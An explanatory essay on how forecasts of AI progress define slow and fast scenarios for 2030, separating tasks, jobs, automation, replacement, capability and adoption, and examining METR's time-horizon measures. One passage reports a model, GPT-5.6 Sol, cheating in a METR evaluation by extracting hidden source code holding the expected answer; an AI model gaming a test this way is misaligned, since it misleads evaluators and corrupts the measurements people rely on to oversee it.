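# Slow and Fast AI Progress, and Whether Automating Job Tasks Amounts to General Intelligence

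## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the work that AI will be able to do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a report on a survey of AI experts, describes three such scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, "AI can handle roughly half of all freelance software-engineering jobs" that would have taken an experienced person about eight hours in 2025.

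People read that sentence in very different ways. Software engineering is skilled work and clients pay well for it, so AI that finishes half of the day-long commissions on the market can look like a near-substitute for a trained mind. Yarrow Bouchard, writing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), judged the slow scenario as a whole to be "nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI is artificial general intelligence: AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of work or thought. (Definitions differ, among other things on how wide the range must be and whether it includes physical work.)

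Other readers notice the words "half" and "freelance", and the eight hours, and picture a useful assistant that takes on short, self-contained pieces of work, fails at many of them, and leaves everything larger to people. Benjamin Tereick read the scenario roughly this way in his reply to Bouchard. Murphy and colleagues, who wrote it, also describe their slow scenario this way, as "a capable assistant that augments human work but doesn't replace it".

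Both camps could agree on every fact about how AI systems perform and still disagree here, because the argument runs three questions together:

1. What marks AI progress as slow or fast?
2. When does automating the tasks in a job become replacing the worker?
3. Does either of these, automated tasks or a replaced worker, show that AI has general intelligence?

Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer on the others. Someone might expect AI to run complaint lines without human staff by 2030 but deny that this takes general intelligence. Someone else might think that AGI is close but that programmers will keep their jobs for decades, because companies change slowly and clients like to deal with people.

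### The survey behind the scenarios

The three scenarios come from the first round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods and applies them to high-stakes decisions. According to *About FRI*, the institute builds on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, and also convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as bioweapons and nuclear risk. LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its panel every month. The panel had 339 experts in the 2025 report, drawn from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do "superforecasters", people whose predictions were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Panelists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasons. "Longitudinal" means that the organisers follow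 the same people over time. They plan to continue for at least three years, and in spring 2026 they asked the panel one of the original questions again (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Part of the trouble with the sentence about freelance work is the word "jobs". A freelance job is a commission, such as repairing a checkout page or connecting a form to a database. Labour statisticians use the word for something larger. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, maintains the standard international classification of occupations. Its *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of "tasks and duties" that one person performs or is meant to perform, whether for an employer or in self-employment.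 An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar.

By that definition, a freelance programmer has one job. That job includes perhaps a hundred commissions a year, as well as finding clients, quoting prices, chasing invoices and helping customers when their websites go down. AI that can complete half of the day-long commissions can do much of this job. It still cannot do half of all freelancers' jobs, though a quick reading of the sentence suggests it can.

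A *task* is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a fixed bug or an answered complaint. A *skill* is an ability that a worker brings to many tasks. Employers often infer skills from tasks, as when they give a candidate a small programming exercise and conclude from the result that the candidate can program. The inference mostly works for people, because someone who can do the exercise can usually do many related tasks too. Much of the dispute over AGI concerns whether the same inference works for AI.

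An example makes these distinctions easier to remember. A software engineer at a company that sells appointment-booking software to clinics might divide her 40-hour week as follows (the figures are invented).

| Part of the week | Hours | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 | A new reminder feature, two fixed bugs |
| Reviewing colleagues' code | 8 | Changes approved or sent back |
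| Agreeing requirements | 10 | A decision, reached with a clinic manager and the sales team, on what to build next |
| Answering for failures | 6 | Lost bookings restored, an explanation to the client, blame if her change was the cause |

Each row includes many tasks, and the last row also includes a duty. Restoring the lost bookings is a task because it has a result and an end. Being accountable to the employer and the client is a duty, and she has it all week, even when nothing breaks. The ILO's phrase "tasks and duties" covers both, and anyone who treats a job as only a list of tasks has to explain what happened to the duties.

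Her *occupation* is software developer. The ILO's classification puts software developers in their own group, separate from systems analysts, web developers and applications programmers. It groups jobs by how similar their main tasks are, so the tasks within an occupation can change a good deal while its name stays the same.

Researchers who study automation mostly start from tasks. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) defines tasks as "what people do at work" and treats an occupation as a bundle of them. On this view, AI changes the workforce task by task, and one advance can affect many sectors at once, because some tasks are common to nearly all of them. The engineer writes notes after her meeting with the clinic manager. The clinic manager probably does too, and so does the company's lawyer. AI that writes good meeting notes changes all three jobs without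 eliminating any of them.

### Helping, automating and replacing

The claim that AI can do a task could mean anything from producing a helpful draft to producing work that needs no revision. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's answers to thousands of text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The workers used a scale of 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would see each answer. A rating of 1 to 3 means somebody would have to redo much or all of the work. A rating of 4 to 6 means the answer helps but a person must still revise it. Mertens and colleagues count this as augmentation, meaning help for a worker who remains in charge of the task. A rating of 7 or higher counts as potential automation, because the manager could use the answer as delivered.

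A score of 7, however, means only that the answer meets the minimum requirements. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. So two people who both say that AI "can automate" a task may have quite different standards in mind.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) draws the line in nearly the same place but distinguishes two quantities that people often merge. One is the share of a worker's time that AI could save on a task. The other is the share of the task that AI could complete from end to end, to an acceptable professional standard, without anyone performing or redoing the work. A draft that a person must substantially revise does not count toward the second share.

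The gap between these quantities can be large. Say AI drafts all of the engineer's code for the week, but the draft has problems throughout, and she needs four hours to fix code that would have taken her sixteen hours to write. AI has saved 75% of her coding time, or 30% of her whole week, but has completed none of the coding independently. People could therefore cite the same week as evidence of a revolution in programming, using the 75%, or as evidence that AI is a mere tool, using the zero.

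Even if AI improved until its code needed no correction, the engineer's job would be only *partially automated*, because AI would do some of its tasks and she would do the rest, which are 24 hours of reviewing, agreeing requirements and answering for failures. *Full replacement* would mean that AI does everything the job requires, so that no person is needed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, applies a stricter version of the same idea to whole occupations. It defines an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines" could do the work "better and more cheaply" than people do. A machine doesn't meet this definition if an engineer has to check its output or if it does the work only adequately. Respondents had to disregard any part of an occupation in which being human is an advantage in itself, and the survey's example is being accepted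 as a jury member.

It is unclear whether that exemption covers answering for failures, because being human may not be an advantage in itself in that part of the engineer's job. A clinic that has lost a day's bookings may want a person to explain and apologise, or it may be satisfied with a refund and a contract that makes the software company liable. If the clinic wants a person, the 2024 survey's definition sets that part of the job aside, and the occupation can still count as fully automatable. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* instead treats humans as keeping the advantage wherever law or institutions require a person, or wherever the work loses its value when AI does it. The same engineer, working with the same AI, could therefore count as fully automatable under the survey's definition but hard to replace under the paper's.

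People can also lose their jobs long before full replacement. Imagine that the booking company employs ten engineers with identical weeks. AI takes over all the coding, and its code takes no longer to review than a colleague's did. That leaves 240 hours of work a week for people, enough for six engineers, so the company might dismiss four. A newspaper could reasonably report that AI had replaced four engineers, although AI cannot do the whole job of any of the ten. The company might instead keep all ten and build more software. Which of these happens depends not only on which tasks AI can do, but also on how much software the clinics want to buy and at what price.

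### Capability and adoption

*Capability* is what an AI system can do. *Adoption* is how widely people use it. LEAP's scenarios concern only capability. Murphy and colleagues told their panelists that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from being used for work it can do. The 2024 survey of AI researchers also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

A company may have ordinary reasons to keep people on a task that a machine could do. In the early 2010s Nissan used industrial robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but sparingly in its Indian ones. The technology was much the same in both countries, but labour in India was cheap enough that people kept the work. The booking company might leave a capable AI system idle for similar reasons. Its contracts with clinics may forbid it to show patient records to outside software, or nobody may have found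 the time to connect the system to fifteen years of old code.

Adoption can also outpace capability. A company can put a chatbot on its complaints line and announce the savings while most of the complaints go unresolved. Usage figures and layoffs are therefore poor evidence of what AI can do, especially when managers lay people off because of what they expect AI to do next year.

Public debate usually mixes doubts about AI's capability with doubts about its economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that anyone forecasting those effects is forecasting both how capable AI will become and how far it will spread. To separate the two, they asked economists, AI company staff and others what would happen to growth and employment in each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. A respondent who expects little economic change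 even in the rapid scenario doubts that capability will quickly produce economic effects. If a respondent expects great change in that scenario but thinks the scenario is unlikely, the doubt is about whether AI will become that capable.

"Slow", then, describes what AI can do by 2030, not how much workplaces will change. If every company adopted the AI in the slow scenario at once, offices could change more than in a rapid scenario where regulators and cautious managers kept most of the new systems out.

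## What separates the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030

Each scenario is a few paragraphs of examples from settings such as laboratories, call centres, kitchens and chip factories. Panelists had to judge each description as a whole. The table condenses eight fields from the text in Murphy and colleagues, which Karger and colleagues reused almost word for word.

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
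|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; rarely a new and workable solution to a hard problem | Automated labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Software | About half of the freelance jobs that took an experienced person around 8 hours in 2025 | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
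| Customer service | Helps a human team and resolves most complaints | Could probably replace nearly the whole team, unless customers object on principle | No human agent does better than AI |
| Novels | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | 100,000-word drafts that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Music | A 3-minute song as good as a major label's release | A 5-minute song as good as the labels' best | An album as good as a Grammy Album of the Year |
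| Personal assistance | Well-defined errands of up to an hour; plans and books a week's family holiday | Also changes the bookings when the weather, a delay or the family requires it | No holiday example, but AI beats human schedulers and bookkeepers |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere a person could | Robo-taxis go anywhere a human driver can | They also go off-road, and are on average 99.9% safer than human drivers |
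| Household robots | Make coffee and handle the dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people, without help | Work in any home in the world, beat most people, and fix the plumbing if it fails |

### What counts as achieved

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so a capability counts once there is a system that has it and is cheap and reliable enough.

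The computing must cost no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task", which could mean the professional's time or the AI's. Suppose a freelancer who charges $75 an hour needs eight hours for a job that takes AI twenty minutes. The computing may cost up to $600 if the phrase refers to the freelancer's eight hours, but only $25 if it refers to the AI's twenty minutes. Under both readings, the limit covers only computing and excludes the wages of anyone who checks the AI's work.

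In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AGI would exist, using a looser cost rule that allowed the AI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. A system that did every desk job at three times the human wage could therefore meet the cost requirement for AGI, but none of its work would count under the scenarios' rules.

AI must do the task at least as dependably as people who do it for a living. Murphy and colleagues specify professionals in 2025, while Karger and colleagues leave out the year, which makes their standard higher if professionals become more reliable by 2030. Under this condition, "half of all freelance jobs" in the slow scenario must mean that AI does half of the jobs dependably, which is a much stricter requirement than a 50% success rate across all jobs. A freelancer who failed at half of their jobs would soon have no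 clients.

### What changes from one scenario to the next

Karger and colleagues list five areas of ability as the indicators behind the scenarios: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Within each area, the slow and rapid examples differ in a small set of variables, several of which usually change together.

The most visible difference between the scenarios is the length of the tasks AI can do. In the slow scenario, it handles software jobs of up to eight hours and hour-long office errands. In the moderate scenario, it handles software jobs of up to five days and office projects of several days, in which it manages suppliers and budgets. In the rapid scenario, software jobs have no length limit, and AI can run a publishing house or a film studio. Longer tasks are harder partly because mistakes have time to accumulate. The slow scenario's AI writes a decent short story,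 but over a novel it loses track of the plot and drifts in style.

The share of tasks at a given length also rises from half to almost all. Software is the most precise of the eight fields because it is the only one with both a task length and a share of tasks.

The scenarios also differ in the human standard used to judge AI. In the slow scenario, AI matches a capable PhD student or a competent assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches prizewinning novelists and highly competent chief executives. The standard doesn't rise evenly across fields, though. Even in the slow scenario, AI can make a song that meets the professional standard of a major record label release, but its novel would be unpublishable without heavy rewriting.

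People do less of the work as AI improves, and their role sometimes changes. In the slow scenario, human-run labs make nearly all the breakthroughs, while AI cleans data and edits prose. In the moderate scenario, automated labs have human research assistants, which partly reverses the old division of labour. In the rapid scenario, people mostly choose the direction and leave the daily work to machines.

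For physical work, the scenarios differ mainly in how varied a setting robots can handle. All three describe nearly the same task, unloading a dishwasher. The robot needs a consistent environment in the slow scenario and can work in any home in the United States in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it can work anywhere in the world and put the dishes away according to local custom.

Driving works the same way. The moderate scenario requires "Level 5" autonomy, the top grade on the car industry's scale. A Level 5 car must handle any road in its region, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. It may stop in a white-out snowstorm, as a person would have to. A fleet that served every American city but couldn't drive in ordinary snow would still be in the slow scenario. Waymo, whose cars are one grade below Level 5, already reported more than 250,000 paid rides a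 week in April 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues. The slow scenario therefore ranges from roughly that service to one that fails only on a few roads and in some bad weather.

The scenarios also differ in how many separate systems can share the work. Each capability only has to belong to "some AI system", so eight unrelated products could together satisfy the slow scenario, even if the one that writes songs can't drive. One example in the rapid scenario rules this out for creative work, because a single AI agent writes the prizewinning novel, turns it into a film, negotiates both contracts and launches the marketing. Karger and colleagues also required a single system in a separate question about household robots. One robot had to do at least four of five chores (the dishwasher, the laundry, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming), succeed in more than 99% of attempts, and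 do them as well as the median person.

### Software, from half of the day-long jobs to no better human

An invented example of the freelance programmer's year shows how far apart the software thresholds are. Of 100 commissions, 50 take 8 hours each, 40 take 20 hours each and 10 take 60 hours each, for a total of 1,800 hours of work.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the 8-hour commissions, which make up 25 of the 100 commissions but only 200 of the 1,800 hours, or 11%. Murphy and colleagues give no share for longer jobs, so the calculation assumes that AI can do none of them, and the figure would be higher if it could do some.

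In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all commissions that take up to five working days, including the 20-hour ones. That is nearly 90 of the hundred commissions and up to 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of the work. The programmer still handles the ten large projects, a few awkward small ones, and finding clients.

The slow and moderate scenarios differ in both the length of the jobs AI can do and the share of those jobs it can do, so some plausible worlds between the two are not described. AI might do every 8-hour job but hardly any that take a week, or it might do half of the jobs at every length up to five days. A client with a week-long project would find these two worlds quite different.

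In the rapid scenario, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI. This replaces the measures of job length and share with a comparison to the best person in the market. The test is much harder than it may look because freelancers specialise. If one is the best in the world at repairing a particular kind of old banking system, AI would have to equal that person too.

Even here, the word "freelance" limits the claim. Freelance clients usually describe what they want when they commission work, so competing with freelancers would test little of the clinic-software engineer's work in agreeing requirements and taking responsibility for failures. Short versions of the scenarios tend to leave out the word "freelance". *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's own announcement of its first results, describes AI in the rapid scenario as outcompeting "any human software engineer".

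### Customer service, where replacement enters

In the scenarios, AI replaces workers earliest and most clearly in customer service. In the slow scenario, a company keeps its human agents and "augments its customer service team with AI". In the moderate scenario, a company that wants to replace nearly all of its team "can probably get away with it". In the rapid scenario, no human agent can outperform AI, so a company would keep people only for reasons other than performance.

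The slow scenario is defined by the number of complaints AI resolves, the moderate one by the number of staff, and the rapid one by how AI compares with the best agent. These measures don't share a scale, because the number of complaints resolved is a poor guide to the number of staff needed. Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints a month. AI resolves 6,000 of them, all about lost passwords and late parcels, which used to take an agent five minutes each. The other 4,000 are about disputed charges and broken promises and take half an hour each. AI has resolved "most complaints", as in the slow scenario, but it has replaced 500 of the 2,500 hours agents used to work, so the company still needs four-fifths of their time.

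The moderate scenario also sets a modest standard for so large a change. "Get away with it" suggests service that customers will put up with, although the general condition on reliability still requires AI to be as dependable as the agents it replaces. The scenario doesn't count objections to AI on principle, which are one of the better reasons a company might have for keeping people. "Nearly all" also means that some human staff remain. In their short summary of the moderate scenario, Murphy and colleagues write that AI can "fully replace customer service teams", which is a stronger claim than the text their panelists judged.

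In the other fields, AI replaces people later or only in part. In the moderate scenario, AI drafts a publishable novel, which is most of a novelist's work, but a human editor still works on the manuscript. Software engineers lose their shorter commissions and keep the long ones. The moderate scenario therefore includes both call centres with almost no staff and publishing houses that keep all their editors.

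### Which half, and which complaints?

"Half of all freelance jobs" could mean the simpler half or a mix of easy and hard jobs. If AI can do only the simpler half, the jobs left are those that need judgement, and experienced freelancers may hardly notice. If it can do a mix, it can do work of every kind that fits into a day, and the jobs it still can't do are harder to explain. A panelist could reasonably have had either of these very different AI systems in mind.

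Whether AI can do half the jobs also depends on which jobs are counted. Murphy and colleagues define a job's length by how long it would have taken in 2025, so the length doesn't change if freelancers later work faster with AI's help, but they don't fix the set of jobs. Suppose AI can do 50 of every 100 day-long commissions on the 2025 market, and by 2030 clients use AI directly for 40 of those 50 instead of paying people. AI can then do only 10 of the 60 commissions still on the market. Its share has fallen from a half to a sixth although its ability hasn't changed, and someone who looked only at the 2030 market would conclude that AI had failed to reach the slow scenario.

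Vague wording causes similar trouble elsewhere in the slow scenario, where short stories are "respectable" and AI "rarely" solves difficult problems. Bouchard found the research example ambiguous because it could mean that AI occasionally makes a real breakthrough of its own, or only that it helps people who do.

The institute's AGI question from spring 2026 is worded more precisely. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. These figures are hard to measure, and someone still has to list the tasks. But people who disagree about whether AI has met the definition at least know which figures they dispute.

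### Is "slow" a plateau or nearly AGI?

In their paper's summary, Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements over 2025. Bouchard read the same scenario as AGI or nearly so, noting that AI could largely automate a range of work in it, including the work of research assistants, programmers, musicians and travel agents. Tereick thought most of the listed capabilities were close to what AI could do in 2025. One of the survey's authors, replying under Bouchard's post, mentioned people who believed the slow scenario had already arrived.

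Much of this disagreement depends on whether the examples are a complete list of what AI can do or only a sample. The slow scenario describes a set of useful products if AI can do these dozen things and little else, but something much more general if they represent thousands of other tasks of similar difficulty. Bouchard raised the broader reading in the discussion, and it is unclear from the scenario text which reading is correct.

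How capable AI is in the slow scenario depends on how one phrase is read. An AI system at home drafts emails, tops up the grocery order and collates the news, and it matches a competent human assistant on any well-defined task of an hour or less. Read narrowly, "any task" means errands like these, and the system is little more than a good household app. A commenter on Bouchard's post read it broadly and asked whether it included problems from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. A human assistant could spend an hour on those puzzles, and a system that matched the assistant on any task of that length would come close to general ability over short periods.

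Neither "nearly AGI" nor "plateau" fits the scenario well. "Nearly AGI" is hard to reconcile with the limits that Murphy and colleagues wrote into it: novels that need rewriting, breakthroughs that come almost entirely from people, and robots that need help in a tidy kitchen. "Plateau" is wrong for at least the robots. Bouchard, who considered the prediction website Metaculus optimistic about AI, noted that its forecasters did not expect a household robot able to do various chores until mid-2032. The chores in the two descriptions match only loosely, but if a scenario for 2030 includes robots that optimistic forecasters expect only later, progress has not stopped in that scenario.

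The slow scenario's description matters more because there is no option for slower progress. "Slow" is the closest label both for a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025 and for one in which everything in the slow scenario came true, including household robots, so an answer of "slow" doesn't show which the respondent expects. Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, argued that this is acceptable because panelists choose the scenario that matches best, so "slow" includes anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one of stagnation or modest, incremental gains. Tereick, who otherwise defended the question, agreed that it might have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios.

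### How to classify mixed progress

The scenarios combine fields that may not advance together. Murphy and colleagues anticipated this and told panelists to choose the scenario that fits "in sum". Panelists agreed most about robotics as a limitation, and one expected rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robots.

A hypothetical scorecard for the end of 2030 illustrates the difficulty. A score of 0 means below the slow scenario, 1 means slow, 2 means moderate and 3 means rapid.

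| Field | What AI can do in this invented world | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finishes ten-year projects in a few months | 3 |
| Software | Matches or beats every freelancer | 3 |
| Customer service | Could replace nearly a whole team | 2 |
| Novels | Writes drafts that need only normal editing | 2 |
| Music | Equals the best songs on major labels | 2 |
| Personal assistance | Plans a holiday and rebooks it after a cancelled flight | 2 |
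| Driving | Drives without a person in many cities, but not everywhere | 1 |
| Household robots | Cannot reliably unload a dishwasher in any home | 0 |

If the label depends on the lowest score, this world falls below the slow scenario because of the dishwasher. A world where AI does ten years of research in a few months would then get a lower label than one where AI only writes good literature reviews and its robots can make coffee. Connacher Murphy ruled out this approach for LEAP, where a scenario can be the best match even if AI has not achieved everything in it.

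Using the median changes the result to moderate, because four of the eight scores are 2, two are lower and two are higher. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are, so it would stay at 2 even if the robots became the best in the world. It also gives a song the same weight as all of scientific research.

A "best match in sum" depends on how much each field matters. One way to calculate it is to measure the distance between the scorecard and each scenario:

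$$D(s) = \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - s|$$

Here $x_i$ is the score in field $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that field (the weights add up to 1), and $s$ is 1 for slow, 2 for moderate and 3 for rapid. The scenario with the smallest distance is the best match. With equal weights the best match is again moderate, because the median minimises this kind of distance.

Suppose one panelist cares mostly about research and software and gives them 30% each, with 10% each for customer service and personal assistance and 5% for each of the other four fields. The distances are 1.55 for slow, 0.75 for moderate and 0.55 for rapid, so this panelist chooses rapid. A second panelist agrees with the first about every fact on the scorecard but thinks that machines in the physical world are the real test. This panelist gives driving and household robots 30% each, research and software 10% each, and the other four fields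 5% each. The distances are then 0.90 for slow, 1.10 for moderate and 1.70 for rapid, so the second panelist chooses slow.

Panelists answering the LEAP question choose their own weights. The institute plans to ask a panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches AI's capabilities, and to keep the mix of experts close to the original panel's: 40% from computer science, 35% from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics. A panel with more roboticists might choose a different scenario for the same AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five indicators, but in a separate question about which kind of progress would help the economy most.

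The sensible rule depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to know whether software wages will fall can weight software heavily and ignore household robots. Someone who claims that AI can do everything a person can do needs the lowest score, because a single failure refutes the claim. The institute's AGI definition works like a lowest-score rule, because AI must pass in every occupation it covers, but it leaves out physical work. If driving and household robots are also excluded as physical work, the lowest remaining score is 2, and the same world is rated moderate instead of below slow.

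## Other ways of telling slow progress from fast

LEAP's scenarios describe how capable AI is at the end of 2030, regardless of how it got there. People who call progress slow or fast often mean instead how quickly AI improves from year to year, whether that improvement is speeding up, or how much the economy changes as a result. AI could be very capable by the end of 2030 even if its improvement were slowing down.

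### The level reached by a date

The British government also plans around levels of AI capability, but uses different thresholds. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning tool for civil servants, groups five scenarios into three trajectories. In the first, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the second, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains. In the third, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

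The first trajectory includes a scenario called Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and other fields where results are easy to check. That is much closer to LEAP's rapid scenario than to its slow one, in which AI can do half of the day-long freelance jobs. But Slow Burn's robots only do repetitive work in controlled places such as factories, while those in LEAP's slow scenario already make coffee in some homes. Two forecasters who both expect "slow" progress may therefore expect quite different capabilities.

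Slow Burn counts as slow because AI still struggles with open-ended tasks and novel insights, doesn't retain new skills well, and needs a person to step in now and then. It also remains worse than skilled people at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements.

The office's labels also mix the level of capability with the rate of progress, because they describe progress as having slowed, continued or taken off. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, when computing power and specialised data run short. Even the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, means AI that is substantially more capable than in 2026.

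Another scenario, Open Frontier, has the same capability score as Slow Burn, but in it companies adopt AI much more widely and considerably more people lose their jobs.

### The rate of improvement

To measure a rate, researchers need a quantity they can follow for years. The best known is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works,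 since AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

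If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon at the start and $d$ is the doubling time in months. Solving for $t$ gives the time needed to reach any longer horizon $h$:

$$t = d \times \log_2(h/h_0)$$

| From 27 hours to | Doublings needed | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, a working week | 0.57 | 2.0 months | 6.8 months |
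| 2,000 hours, a work-year | 6.21 | 22 months | 75 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI's time horizon would reach one work-year in the autumn of 2028 at the faster rate and in early 2033 at the slower one. Even if progress slowed to less than a third of its present rate, with a doubling time of 12 months, the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 460 hours, or eleven working weeks. That is much longer than the longest freelance jobs in LEAP's moderate scenario, which take five days.

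### Success half the time

A 50% horizon longer than such jobs is not enough for LEAP's moderate scenario, in which AI does "almost all" of them. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A client could have relied on it for only about a third of these tasks, and might not have known which ones.

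A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

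METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, so the stricter standard mostly causes a delay. A fourfold gap is two doublings, or about seven months at the November rate. The trend at 99% is harder to know, because METR would need many more tasks, all very short, to measure it.

METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as a day of a professional's work. The people it times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often finish much sooner. The horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to LEAP's freelance jobs but a poor one to the clinic-software engineer's week, which includes meetings and work on fifteen-year-old code. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

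Inside AI companies, the figures are much lower. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October 2026. So on real work at OpenAI, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, rather than 27 hours. This is a strong objection to using METR's horizon to measure job performance, but a weaker objection to the trend, because OpenAI's success rate on tasks of the same length had doubled from 23% in March.

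The long tasks also make the numbers noisy. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is only slightly above the January prediction, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so it's hard to say whether Cotra's January or March judgement was better.

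Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, suggests that the trend holds despite many of these problems. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When growth is fast, an error of that size has a limited effect on forecasts. If the true horizon in November was 12 hours instead of 27, the horizon would reach a work-year about four months later, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

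A more serious limit is that the trend covers work a computer can check. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newer models' designs were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. So models are improving at this work too, but nobody has a doubling time for it.

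### Whether the rate itself is rising

If the doubling time is constant, the time horizon takes as long to grow from 1 hour to 2 as from 1,000 hours to 2,000. This is acceleration when measured in hours and steady progress when measured in doublings. General ability has no natural scale that would make either description the correct one. For time horizons, it is clearer to call progress accelerating only when the doubling time gets shorter.

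By that convention, METR's data are some evidence of acceleration, but not clear evidence. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. But the older set of tasks gave 109 days since 2024, close to the November estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days), so changing the tasks was enough to shorten the estimate by 20 days. The trend has clearly been faster since 2024 than over the longer period, but these figures don't show that it is still speeding up.

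Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that it had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these subjects because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

### When AI speeds up AI research

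Some people call progress fast only when AI drives its own improvement. AI does part of the research that produces the next model, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the research, and the one after that arrives sooner still. This is the feedback criterion, and the extreme form of such feedback is called recursive self-improvement.

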